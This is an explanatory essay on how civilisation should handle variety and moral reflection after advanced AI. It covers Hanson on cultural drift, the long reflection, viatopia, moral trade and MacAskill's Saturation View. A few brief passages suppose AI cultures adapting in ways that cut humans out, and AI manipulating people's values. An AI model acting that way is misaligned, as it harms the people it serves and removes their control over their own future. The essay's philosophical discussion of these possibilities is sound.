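AIs trained on human writing would inherit human norms, including the maladaptive ones. Hanson expects their economy to double every few months or faster. If it doubled every three months, AI cultures would have to adapt 80 times as fast as ours do. Selection could speed up too, because cheap copying could push AI wages down to subsistence. The effect on variety is less clear, because cheap communication would make AI cultures more alike, but different groups might handle the arrival of AI in different ways.

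Hanson has since become somewhat more hopeful. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that people who would never let markets run human life might let them run much of the AI world, where competition could produce adaptive cultures. He sees two obstacles to this: people might protect AIs from markets out of fondness, or force AIs to keep human values out of fear. He considers the delay to cultural evolution a neglected downside of AI safety efforts, and would let AI values change about as much as human values would have changed without AI.

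One reader asked why humans should want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. An AI culture adapts to a market by earning profits and getting copied, but this needn't help any human culture or leave any humans alive. Hanson regards AIs as humanity's descendants, so he could still count a future that belonged to them as a success. In *Are AIs really our descendants?*, the critic who called drift a sideshow also rejects this view, arguing that AIs would inherit people's ideas but not their genes.

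## The view that civilisation should explore first and commit later

Hanson wants many separate cultures because selection among them keeps some of them healthy. Other writers want variety because people can learn from it. They think nobody yet knows which ways of living are best, so a civilisation should try many and put off permanent choices until it understands much more.

### From experiments in living to viatopia

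In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that while people remain imperfect there should be different "experiments of living", so that anyone can test a way of life as long as it doesn't injure others. He also thought that people differ as plants do, and that the same conditions can help one person grow and hold another back. In the long run, the first argument would let a civilisation stop experimenting once the results are clear, but the second implies that it should keep many kinds of life for as long as it contains different kinds of people.

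Robert Nozick built a political theory on similar ideas in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one society could be best for everybody, or that anyone could design the best society from scratch. He proposed a framework in which many communities pursue their own visions, members may leave, and no community may impose its vision on another. A community could be internally strict or even communist. People would find out what works by trying many communities and abandoning the bad ones. Nozick saw that real communities would affect their neighbours, that some might hide the alternatives from their members, and that children would need to learn about those alternatives. His framework therefore needs some authority to protect the right to leave.

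In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposes a "morally exploratory world", which is meant to let the best societies win out over time through individual free choice. He admits that this is paradoxical, because people might have to lock in a few rules, such as freedom of movement, to stop anyone from locking in much more.

Toby Ord and MacAskill have also promoted the *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a flourishing society would be. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes it the second of three phases. Humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keeps it there, then reflects, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which MichaelA (2020) quotes in *Quotes about the long reflection*, suggests "perhaps tens of thousands of years"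 of reflection before a decision such as whether to spread to the stars.

If light sent now can reach galaxies up to about 17 billion light years away, waiting 10,000 years would put only about two in every million of them out of reach. But the long reflection would hold back some kinds of variety. For example, Ord suggests that giving people the freedom to adopt many new biological forms might need to wait.

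MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, which he calls *viatopia*. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, published in January 2026, he defines it as a halfway stage from which a society is on course for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look like. He compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager who has no career in mind, which will give them more choices later.

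The precise definition uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome scores 1 and a worthless future scores 0, a society with a 60% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless future has an expected value of 0.6 and qualifies. A society with the same 60% chance, a 25% chance of a worthless future and a 15% chance of a future as bad as the best feasible one is good has an expected value of 0.45 and does not qualify.

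MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. He argues that past utopias look terrible to later generations and that ours probably would too. Piecemeal work gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects them to once AI far exceeds the best humans in every field. He suggests aiming for things that would help a society whatever it later wanted, such as wealth, knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He also wants to keep options open, have debates in which better arguments tend to win, and maintain enough stability to protect all this. The list is provisional and does not specify which institutions could achieve these goals.

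### Why a long future favours early trials

A simple model shows why the length of the future matters. Suppose a civilisation has two options and chooses one of them in each round. Each result equals the option's true worth plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and one option is truly better by 0.1. A single trial of each reveals almost nothing, since the better option comes out ahead only 53% of the time. The civilisation tries each option *m* times and then commits to the one with the higher average for the rest of its *N* rounds. Compared with someone who knew the answer from the start, it loses on average

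*L* = 0.1 × [*m* + (*N* − 2*m*) × Φ(−0.1√(*m*/2))]

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The first term is the cost of trying the worse option, and the second is the cost of committing to the wrong one. The table gives the value of *m* that makes the loss smallest.

| Total rounds | Best number of trials of each option | Share of all rounds spent on trials | Chance of choosing the better option |
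|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 140 | 28% | 80% |
| 10,000 | about 660 | 13% | 96% |
| 100,000 | about 1,440 | 2.9% | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,270 | 0.45% | 99.96% |

A future 1,000 times as long justifies about 16 times as many trials, but those trials take up a much smaller share of the time. Over a million rounds, a civilisation that commits too soon, after 140 trials of each option, loses about 20,000 units, while the best plan loses about 260.

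Variety makes these trials faster. If each trial lasts a generation of 30 years, one society that alternated between the options would need about 136,000 years to try each one 2,270 times. With 200 societies, half on each option, the same number of trials would take about 700 years, if the societies did not copy each other or suffer the same accidents.

The model leaves out a great deal. Nobody knows the true difference between the options in advance, so nobody could calculate the best number of trials exactly. The options may also change. If each were equally likely to be the better one in every new period of 10,000 rounds, a permanent commitment would do no better than a random choice after the first period. The civilisation would have to test again at the start of every period, which would use 13% of its time.

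Some trials can't be undone. If each trial of an option had a 0.1% chance of making that option permanent, the chance of it becoming permanent would be 13% over 140 trials and 90% over 2,270. Experiments with diets or school systems carry little risk of this, but experiments with self-copying minds or with governments that control all the weapons might carry a lot. A long horizon therefore favours running many trials that people can reverse and being very cautious with the rest.

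### Whether people would agree on the answer

In the model, everyone scores the results in the same way, but real people might watch the same experiments and disagree about which had gone well. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, even in good conditions, people with power are unlikely to come to hold the right moral view and also want to act on it.

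People with very different outlooks now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may end once technology can give people exactly what they want. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences would both cure diseases today. With far more power, the first might create uniform bliss that contained hardly any preferences, which the second would think nearly worthless.

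Pressure to conform also hides disagreement. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation and the church dropped polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so views that seem close today may become very different with further reflection.

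Past moral progress offers some hope, but much of it came about because mistreated groups protested and organised. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do either. Designers could make digital minds that never complain about servitude, and people who don't exist can't object to never being born.

Much better advice from AI would correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but it might not change what people care about. For example, someone choosing a birthday present for their partner may suspect that years of ethical reflection would convince them to spend the money on strangers instead, and still buy the present.

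Greater wealth might also make people more generous once they had satisfied their own needs. Current evidence for this is weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. What people want for themselves might also have no limit, for example if they want more galaxies than a rival has.

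Their most general argument applies whether or not there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, the truth may strike most people as so alien that they refuse to act on it or even to learn it. If there aren't, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences were best and what kinds of mind could have them.

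Disagreement matters more if, as they also assume, only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best, rough agreement on peace, health and freedom might be enough.

### Trading instead of agreeing

Groups that never agree could still each get most of what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the most likely route to a near-best future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. Suppose one group cares mainly about the Milky Way, which accounts for 90% of the value it sees in the universe, while another wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy lives. If they split every galaxy equally, each gets half of what it wants. If the first group instead takes the Milky Way and the second takes everything else, the first gets 90% and the second nearly 100%.

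Groups can also combine their aims. People who want blissful minds and people who want wise ones could create minds that are both. AI might make such bargains easier to find and contracts much harder to break.

Under this plan, committing means settling who may do what and where, and the final arrangement could be as varied as the groups that made it. Some groups might also value the variety itself and help support it. The plan requires the people who bargain to hold a variety of values. If one person in 1,000 holds the best moral view, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random has about a 1% chance of including someone who does, while a group of 10,000 is almost certain to.

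Trade works poorly when groups want the same things for incompatible purposes. Two religions that each want every galaxy for the worship of their own god have little to offer each other, although their values look similar. Either could trade more easily with an environmentalist. This is a problem for the advice to commit late. People who bargain while fairly poor may be satisfied with comfort and security, which take few resources on a cosmic scale. Once they have those, any remaining wishes may be for unlimited resources, and a bargain becomes harder to reach.

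Threats could do more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Bob loses if he gives in, or if he refuses and Alice carries out the threat. Suppose the groups use 98% of all resources to produce good things and 2% to carry out threats. If the bad things weigh 50 times as heavily as the good things that the same resources could have produced, the total is 0.98 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02, slightly worse than an empty universe. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is very little public research on threats, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. They also doubt that every group would accept a legal system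 that prevented threats.

A majority might also forbid what a minority values most. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries ban but which someone who valued only pleasure might regard as the best goods money can buy. He puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at about 5 to 10% of what it could be, up from below 1% in *What We Owe the Future*. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it sets aside the risk of futures full of suffering, where threats matter most.

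### Attractive societies and good ones

Nozick's framework and the morally exploratory world both rely on people moving to better places. Where people move is some evidence of which places are better. Millions of people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, for example, and they had good reasons to go. But migrants judge a society by how it would treat them, so they may move to one that treats others badly.

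Suppose there are two societies with a million residents each. In the first, every resident has a welfare of 8 and owns ten digital servants, each with a welfare of −1. In the second, every resident has a welfare of 7 and nobody has servants. Total welfare is −2 million in the first society and 7 million in the second, yet everyone who is free to move and acts out of self-interest chooses the first. The servants can't move, and their designers may have made them want to stay.

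Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about self-interest in general. People who pursue their own good can make a world much richer, as Adam Smith's butcher and baker do, without creating happy lives for anyone else or protecting things, such as wild nature, that may matter even if they benefit nobody. People also don't always choose what is best for themselves.

The organisers of an exploratory world could give every mind a right to leave its society and forbid societies to profit from harming outsiders. They would first have to decide which beings count as minds and what counts as harm, which are among the moral questions the experiments were supposed to help answer. They could also rely less on movement between societies and more on argument, but the most persuasive ideas may not be the truest either.

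### Who could start a long reflection, and who could end it

Hanson attacked the long reflection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, an October 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that many small choices, made by people who influence each other, add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. The spread of the car is an example. He argued that preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government. People would grow used to a static society devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps for ever.

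In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker argues that humanity could not begin a long reflection without making the kind of decision it was supposed to postpone. Removing the danger of nuclear war, for example, might take a new world order in which one power had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* similarly says that steps that make humanity safer often close off options, which is a reason to doubt that safety and reflection can be separate stages.

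Ord tried to avoid a world government by proposing the fewest binding rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggested a narrower ban that would forbid only changes that are impossible to reverse even in principle, and permit those that are very hard to reverse. Another participant objected that, with unlimited resources, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible.

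The objection is slightly overstated, because nobody could catch a fleet of probes that had left for other galaxies at nearly the speed of light. A ban limited to a few such irreversible steps would not restrict ordinary social change, so it would avoid much of Hanson's criticism. It would still have to bind everyone on Earth, since a single launch could break it.

MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, published by Forethought, proposes a way to start without planning thousands of years ahead. The country that leads in AI could pause development for one month, during which its leaders could decide whether they needed another, with better information and AI advice than they have now. Or the country could invite every other country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI, and the delegates could adopt a temporary one that lasted a year. A dictator might use the same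 process for a worse purpose, turning ten secure years into permanent rule.

Whether a pause continues or ends by default then matters a great deal. Suppose a pause ends unless its members renew it every month, and each renewal has a 95% chance of success. The pause has only a 0.6% chance of lasting through 100 renewals. Suppose instead that the pause continues until 100 countries all vote to end it, and each has an independent 95% chance of voting to do so. The chance of ending it at any one vote is also 0.6%. The first rule would probably end reflection too early, and the second could prolong it long after almost everyone wanted to stop.

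Lengthening the periods helps with the first problem. If each period is twice as long as the last, a pause that begins with one month passes 10,000 years in its seventeenth period. That takes only 16 renewals, which have a 44% chance of all succeeding. But a mistaken renewal becomes more serious each time, because people live with it for twice as long. MacAskill's plan also gives the first decision to whoever leads in AI, who would have to give up some of that lead and invite rivals to help write the rules.

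### How long reflection has to take

Estimates of how long this would take have fallen sharply. In 2018 MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere he mentioned a million years. By 2026 he thought AI might make the process short. Stefan Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that people in the field take seriously the idea that weeks or months could be enough. He thinks this idea confuses two activities, which he calls learning and becoming.

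Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about matters of fact. AI could speed it up enormously, and people could accept the results at once, as they already accept much of what doctors and scientists tell them. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. An AI might simulate a person's next thousand years of reflection and report that the person would end up valuing a particular crystal structure above everything else, but the person would still not value it. In Torges's view, people's values change only through experiences that take place over a lifetime or even generations.

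An AI could also predict what someone will choose after reflecting. This doesn't help the person decide if the prediction would have come true anyway, and if hearing it makes it come true, the AI has made the choice. Simulating the reflection doesn't remove the need to choose either, because different methods of reflection may give different answers, and a person has to choose which method to trust.

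People could avoid the wait by letting an AI act for the wiser selves they would eventually become. In the last part of the essay (which appears in full in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter), Torges argues that this would give control of the future to beings whose values seem alien to the people who have to live in it. He considers handing over control a different choice from waiting, rather than a faster version of it, though he doesn't think it is obviously wrong.

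As he acknowledges, his argument is weaker if moral truths exist and understanding them is enough to make people want to follow them, since people would then only need to learn those truths. He may also understate how quickly values can change. Some people alter their deepest commitments within months, after a religious conversion or the birth of a child, and AI tutors or simulated experiences might make such changes more common. People would then have to judge whether an AI was helping them to grow or manipulating them.

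If Torges is right, human reflection will take generations, while AI systems learn and build much faster. He expects selection to favour people who quickly defer to AI on matters of fact. A group that also let AI decide its values could act while its neighbours were still deliberating, so the slower groups would need a treaty or strong defences to keep any options open.

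## Whether variety is good in itself or only useful

Philosophers disagree about whether variety is valuable for its own sake. A civilisation that already knew which lives were best would no longer need variety to learn from. If it were also safe from disaster, it could fill other star systems with copies of a single excellent life. Some philosophers think that would be the best possible future, and others think it would leave out most of what makes a future worth having.

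### Why adding up wellbeing leads to copies

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. According to its best-known theory, the *total view*, the outcome with the larger sum of wellbeing is better. In practice this theory has usually favoured variety, because governments that forced people to live alike tended to make them worse off. Digital minds could change that, because designers could search for the mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of energy and then copy it exactly.

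Suppose the best design for a mind produces 100 units of wellbeing from a certain amount of energy, and a very different design produces 99. With enough energy for a trillion minds, copies of the best design produce 100 trillion units, while an equal mixture of the two produces 99.5 trillion. On the total view, the copies are better, although the mixture produces only 0.5% less wellbeing. If several designs tied for first place, as a reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested they might, a mixture of them would be as good on the total view as copies of one.

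In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, MacAskill calls this the *monoculture problem*. He shows that it affects almost every prominent theory, because almost all of them accept two principles:

- **Pareto:** if the same individuals exist in two worlds, and some are better off in the first and none are worse off, the first world is better.
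- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

Suppose a world contains a painter, a sailor and a mathematician, whose wellbeing is 90, 95 and 100. Raising the painter and the sailor to 100, without changing what kind of lives they lead, makes the world better by Pareto. This improved world is equally as good, by Anonymity, as a world containing three exact copies of the mathematician, because both have three individuals at 100. The world of copies is therefore better than the original world, and the same steps work for any number of people.

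Theories that rank worlds by average wellbeing also favour the copies, as Forethought points out, and so do theories that value equality, since the copies are equally well off. To avoid this result, a theory has to reject one of the two principles. Anonymity is easier to doubt here, because it assumes that what people's lives are like matters only insofar as it affects how well off they are.

### The case for accepting a uniform world

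The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that the uniform world is better. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, Thornley wrote that turning it into the varied one would mean making a particular person's life worse. That person could be told that the universe is now more varied, but nobody in it would be better off. Thornley cites Bostrom's remark that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, rather than how interesting it is to look at.

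People who prefer the varied world may also be mistaken about why they do. Variety is so often useful that we might still want it in an imagined case where it has no use. We are also unsure which lives are best, so a varied future seems safer. MacAskill accepts that both explanations have some merit, but still prefers the varied world after allowing for them. It is hard to know how far anyone can set such considerations aside when imagining trillions of identical people.

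An EA Forum post, *The Reified Referent*, reduces the case to two beings in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first gets a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both get the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither being would care which world it lived in. The post concludes that anyone who prefers the first world has invented an observer who sees both rooms and enjoys the contrast.

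The same reasoning would rule out caring about inequality between strangers. If the beings in the sealed rooms have wellbeing levels of 2 and 10, neither feels any inequality, yet many people would prefer a world in which both have 6. The post includes this example but leaves it unresolved. It also notes that nobody experiences a sum of wellbeing, though a sum at least counts things that somebody feels. Someone who cares only about totals can therefore consistently dismiss unfelt variety, but someone who already objects to unfelt inequality has less reason to do so.

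### Space capsules and hidden planets

The idea that variety matters in itself is old. Thomas Aquinas wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels need not be better than an angel and a stone. Baum and Owe test the idea by imagining a space capsule that will survive the destruction of everything else in the universe. They would rather put a cup, a ball and a shoe in it than three cups, even though nobody will ever see them. This might be only because the objects are relics of humanity, so they change the example to three unknown kinds of object that have never existed before and will be selected at random. They still hope the capsule will contain one of each kind.

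They are much less sure how much variety is worth. They imagine a genie that will rearrange the whole cosmos in the morally best way. Repeating one pattern of atoms everywhere might produce the most wellbeing. One of them would let the genie repeat that pattern and would use diversity only to break ties. The other would give up some wellbeing for diversity, but not much. Given the two designs above, the first would choose a trillion copies, and the second might accept the mixture.

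Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, asks what we would hope for on a planet that is hidden behind the centre of the galaxy and will never affect us. He expects readers to prefer reefs and rainforests to microbes, and a population with many tastes and moral opinions to one that agrees about everything. He says he has only described this view vividly, not argued for it. His example isolates the value of variety less well than the capsule does, because people who agreed about everything would probably have duller lives, and that alone could explain the preference.

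### How the Saturation View works

None of these thought experiments provides a way to weigh variety against wellbeing, but MacAskill's *Saturation View* gives a formula for it. The formula uses a map of all possible types of experience, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds *intensity* to its own place on the map and to places nearby, in proportion to how good it is. A place gets brighter as its intensity increases, but with diminishing returns, and its brightness approaches a limit without ever reaching it. The value of a world is the total brightness of the map, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

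MacAskill illustrates this with a map of nine cells in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are for types of experience that can be clearly good or clearly bad, and the central cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad. An experience in an outer cell spreads its intensity equally over that cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. An experience in the central cell affects only that cell. A cell with intensity *x* has a brightness of

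*x*/(*x* + 1)

so an intensity of 1 gives 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and no amount gives 1.

In a uniform world, every experience is of the same type. The best place for that type is the middle of one side of the grid, where it touches five other cells and can light six in total. If the total wellbeing is *W*, each of those cells has an intensity of *W*/6, and the value of the world is 6*W*/(*W* + 6), which stays below 6 however many copies there are. A varied world can light all nine cells, and its value can approach 9. The table compares the two when the varied world divides its wellbeing equally among the eight outer types.

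| Total wellbeing | Value of the uniform world | Value of the varied world |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 24 | 4.80 | 6.38 |
| 96 | 5.65 | 8.14 |
| 960 | 5.96 | 8.91 |

A varied world with 24 units of wellbeing is better than a uniform world of any size.

The full theory replaces the nine cells with a continuous space of types:

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) [φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) − φ(*I*⁻(*s*))] d*s*

Here *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experience near type *s*, φ is the function with diminishing returns and a limit, and *C*(*s*) is the most value that type *s* can contribute. MacAskill thinks each experience should count towards only a tiny part of the range of possible types, so a near-perfect future would need trillions of trillions of different kinds of experience.

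MacAskill says in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that, under the saturation view, a second blissful copy adds almost as much value as the first. He contrasts this with a story by Scott Alexander in which God treats two identical blissful people as one person. A copy would then be worthless, but changing the colour of something in the background would restore its full value, and the best future would consist of near-identical lives with trivial differences.

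Someone still has to decide which differences the map treats as trivial. One reader of Forethought's newsletter imagined copying a person who excels at friendship, sport, scholarship and art. If types are broad, that one life covers most of the map, so copying it loses little. If types are very fine, a monk who paints one subject all his life adds something new, but so does every other small variation, and novelty starts to have value for its own sake under the theory. MacAskill is willing to choose the map's structure so that the theory gives plausible results, and he doesn't claim to have found the map in nature.

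### One life and many lives

MacAskill's main argument for readers who don't share his starting intuition is about a single life. If you could live for an extremely long time, you could repeat the best possible moment over and over, or you could have a wide range of wonderful experiences. He thinks most people would choose the range, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Utilitarians often say that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance. If they are right, a preference for variety within a life should carry over to variety across lives.

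A LessWrong reader of *The Saturation View* doubts the first step. If nobody remembers an experience, its twentieth repetition feels just like the first, as a favourite film would to someone who had forgotten it, so the reader would pick the better experience every time. Another reader doubts the second step, arguing that we judge a life as a whole, by how its parts fit together, and that the lives of strangers don't fit together in this way.

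MacAskill answers that all beings might, morally speaking, be parts of one life, though he doesn't want to rely heavily on this. Even someone who thinks boundaries between people are unimportant need not accept it. They could equally treat every moment as separate, which leads back to the total view. The argument shows that valuing variety is consistent with utilitarianism, but not that utilitarianism requires it.

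His other argument is that originals seem to have more value than replicas, as the first carving of Michelangelo's *David* does compared with any copy, and the first journey to the South Pole compared with the thousandth. But a replica of *David* is also worth less because Michelangelo didn't carve it, and the thousandth traveller has a route to follow. Nothing comparable applies to a copied person, whose happiness feels exactly as good as the original's and who may not know there is an original.

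### Help with other puzzles

MacAskill also recommends the view because it helps with problems that seem unrelated to variety. The best known is the *Repugnant Conclusion*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit drew from the total view. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 have a total of 1 trillion. Eleven trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1.1 trillion, so the total view prefers them. In the nine-cell model, barely good experiences light only the central cell, so the value of a world that contains nothing else stays below 1, however large the world is.

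This result requires brightness to have a limit as well as diminishing returns. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why there should be a limit, since a logarithm gives diminishing returns without one. If brightness were ln(1 + *x*), a world with an intensity of 100 in all nine cells would have a value of about 41.5. The central cell alone could match that value with an intensity of about 10¹⁸. A preference for variety would make the Repugnant Conclusion require a larger population, but preventing it requires both the limit and the assumption that barely good experiences occupy a small part of the map.

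Even then, one version of the repugnant conclusion remains. A life can contain great joy and great misery that almost cancel out, leaving it barely worth living. A commenter on the EA Forum summary of *The Saturation View* points out that enormous numbers of such lives could be as varied as anyone liked. If everyone's joys were different but everyone's misery was of the same kind, the joys would add value across most of the map, while the misery would subtract value from only a small part of it. MacAskill accepts this when the units on the map are experiences rather than whole lives. He doesn't find it repugnant himself, and he has commissioned research into what most people think.

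The limit also prevents what philosophers call *fanaticism*. On the total view, it is better to give up a guaranteed 10¹² units of wellbeing for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10²², because the gamble is worth 10¹³ on average. In the nine-cell model, no outcome is worth more than 9, so a guaranteed value of 4.5 is better than any gamble that has less than an even chance of success and produces nothing if it fails.

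### When everyone is worse off

Despite these benefits, on this view a change can count as an improvement even if it harms everyone. In the nine-cell model, a world of eight people who all have the same type of experience, each with a wellbeing of 12, has a total wellbeing of 96 and a value of 5.65. If the same people instead had eight different types of experience and a wellbeing of 3 each, the value would rise to 6.38, even though each person would lose three-quarters of their wellbeing and the total would fall to 24.

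Tarsney himself, writing with Geruso and Spears in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023), calls a result of this kind a decisive problem for another theory, which adds up the average wellbeing of each generation. In their example, one generation consists of two people with a wellbeing of 21 and 31, and the next of a single person with 11. The averages, 26 and 11, add up to 37. If the person with 21 is born a generation later and everyone loses one unit, the averages become 30 and 15, and the sum rises to 45.

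A defender of the Saturation View can reply that moving a birth from one generation to another achieves nothing that anyone would value, whereas the eight people's world has become more varied. MacAskill adds that a strict Pareto principle also rules out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond their contribution to people's wellbeing. His theory keeps a weaker version of the principle, under which making people better off always improves the world if their types of experience stay the same. This defence works only for someone who already thinks variety is valuable enough to justify a loss to everyone, which Thornley denies.

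Inequality raises a milder version of the problem. A reader named Vitalik asked whether, in a world of a billion equally comfortable people, the view would support giving one person extra resources to create the missing "wealthy tycoon". MacAskill agrees that it can, but only if the money makes that person's life different in kind, because wellbeing is not part of what defines a type. If variety stays the same, inequality is either neutral or bad on this view. He also prefers to count experiences rather than whole lives, partly because counting lives would favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones.

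### Varied tortures and cheap suffering

Variety seems less attractive when the experiences are bad. Suppose Satan can torture a vast number of people in different ways or all in the same way. MacAskill has a weak feeling that the varied torture is worse, and Baum and Owe tentatively agree that fewer kinds of pain would be better. Others find it absurd that variety should matter when the amount of suffering is the same. The theory can accommodate their view by treating all bad experiences as a single type.

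A deeper problem remains whichever way the theory classifies suffering. If suffering also has diminishing effects, adding more hardly matters once there is already a lot. In a single cell, raising the intensity of suffering from 0 to 1 reduces the world's value by 0.5. Raising it from 99 to 100 reduces it by about 0.0001, or 5,000 times less, though the extra victims suffer just as much. On this theory, adding them could even be worthwhile if it produced one new, barely good experience. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

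The theory could instead add up suffering without any limit, but fanaticism would then return. A tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia. MacAskill's preferred remedy is to make diminishing returns set in very late. With the function

φ(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*¹⁰)^(1/10)

brightness is still proportional to intensity, to within about one part in 10,000, when it is halfway to the limit. Cheap suffering would then arise only among astronomical numbers of near-copies. This also helps with a worry raised on LessWrong, that the suffering of farmed animals would count for less because so many of them suffer in similar ways. It doesn't help in a future that has astronomical numbers of digital minds, which is the kind of future the theory is for.

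### Lives elsewhere in the universe

If variety is good in itself, the value of creating a person also depends on people the choice doesn't affect. For example, if distant aliens have already had enough experiences like ours, then ours add less value. Philosophers call a theory *separable* if people who are unaffected by a choice never change which option is better. The total view is separable, but no theory that values variety in itself can be, because variety is a relation between lives. MacAskill replies that if each experience covers only a tiny part of the range of possible experiences, the lives of the ancient Egyptians will rarely matter to our choices. He thinks that if a perfect copy of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, that would be a good reason to create something else.

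The reply is less comforting if the universe is infinite. In a large enough and random enough universe, every possible experience happens infinitely often. On the Saturation View, value is then already at its maximum, and nothing anyone does can change it. The total view has trouble with infinity too, since it gives the same infinite sum to endless people with a wellbeing of 2 and endless people with a wellbeing of 1. The Saturation View does better when some kinds of life are missing, because adding a few of them improves even an infinite monoculture. But MacAskill concedes that our universe may have none missing.

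He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more good life always adds a little. Any ordinary difference outweighs an infinitely small one, so anyone who gave even a small probability to the universe being finite could decide almost entirely by what would be best in that case.

### If wellbeing depends on other people

The problem with endless copies may have a simpler explanation. The proof assumes that a copy of the best-off person would be as well off as the original. But much of what makes a life good involves other people, and a reader of Forethought's newsletter points out that a copied mathematician's friends and family would not exist. The copies would either be deceived about almost everything they cared about or know that they had only copies of themselves to talk to. On theories that count real relationships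 as part of wellbeing, the copies would be worse off than the original, so the varied world could be better even on the total view.

This explains much of the intuition without giving variety any value of its own, but it still permits copying on a larger scale. A reader of MacAskill's replies accepts that a planner could find the best possible community and repeat that instead, and doesn't think endless copies of an improved Earth would be obviously worse than a more varied universe. Anyone who disagrees must value variety for some reason other than its effects on the people who live with it. The explanation also depends on a theory of wellbeing, because if only feelings matter, a convincing illusion of friendship is as good as real friendship.

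Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects both the copies and MacAskill's formula. It builds on Mill's case for experiments in living, and treats variety as both a condition and a result of people developing freely. On this view, no theorist could map the good ways to live in advance. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found the best life, but it leaves open what a civilisation should do if its people freely converge on the same one.

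### Variety as a moral public good

Such a convergence could disappoint the people who took part in it. A *public good*, such as clean air, benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it, so people tend to provide too little of it. MacAskill suggests that variety could be a *moral* public good, something people want because they think it makes the world better rather than because it improves their own lives.

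Imagine 1,000 groups that can each choose a way of life. The best gives its members a wellbeing of 100, and every other gives 99. Each group also values variety, and counts each additional way of life in the world as worth 0.01. If all 1,000 groups have chosen the best life, a group that switches loses 1 and gains only 0.01, so none switches. But if 999 groups each took up a different alternative, each would lose 1 and gain about 10. All 1,000 groups would prefer that world, but no group can bring it about alone.

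Groups could bring about a varied future by agreement, as they do when they trade over moral aims. The gain depends on how much they value variety. If each group valued an additional way of life at less than about 0.001, even 999 new ones would not make up for the loss, and someone who uses diversity only to break ties would never accept a loss for it. If the Saturation View is right, the agreement would also have to include ways of life far from familiar ones. A future full of joyful and very different humans might still cover only a small part of the range of possible lives, with no alien or artificial forms of life.

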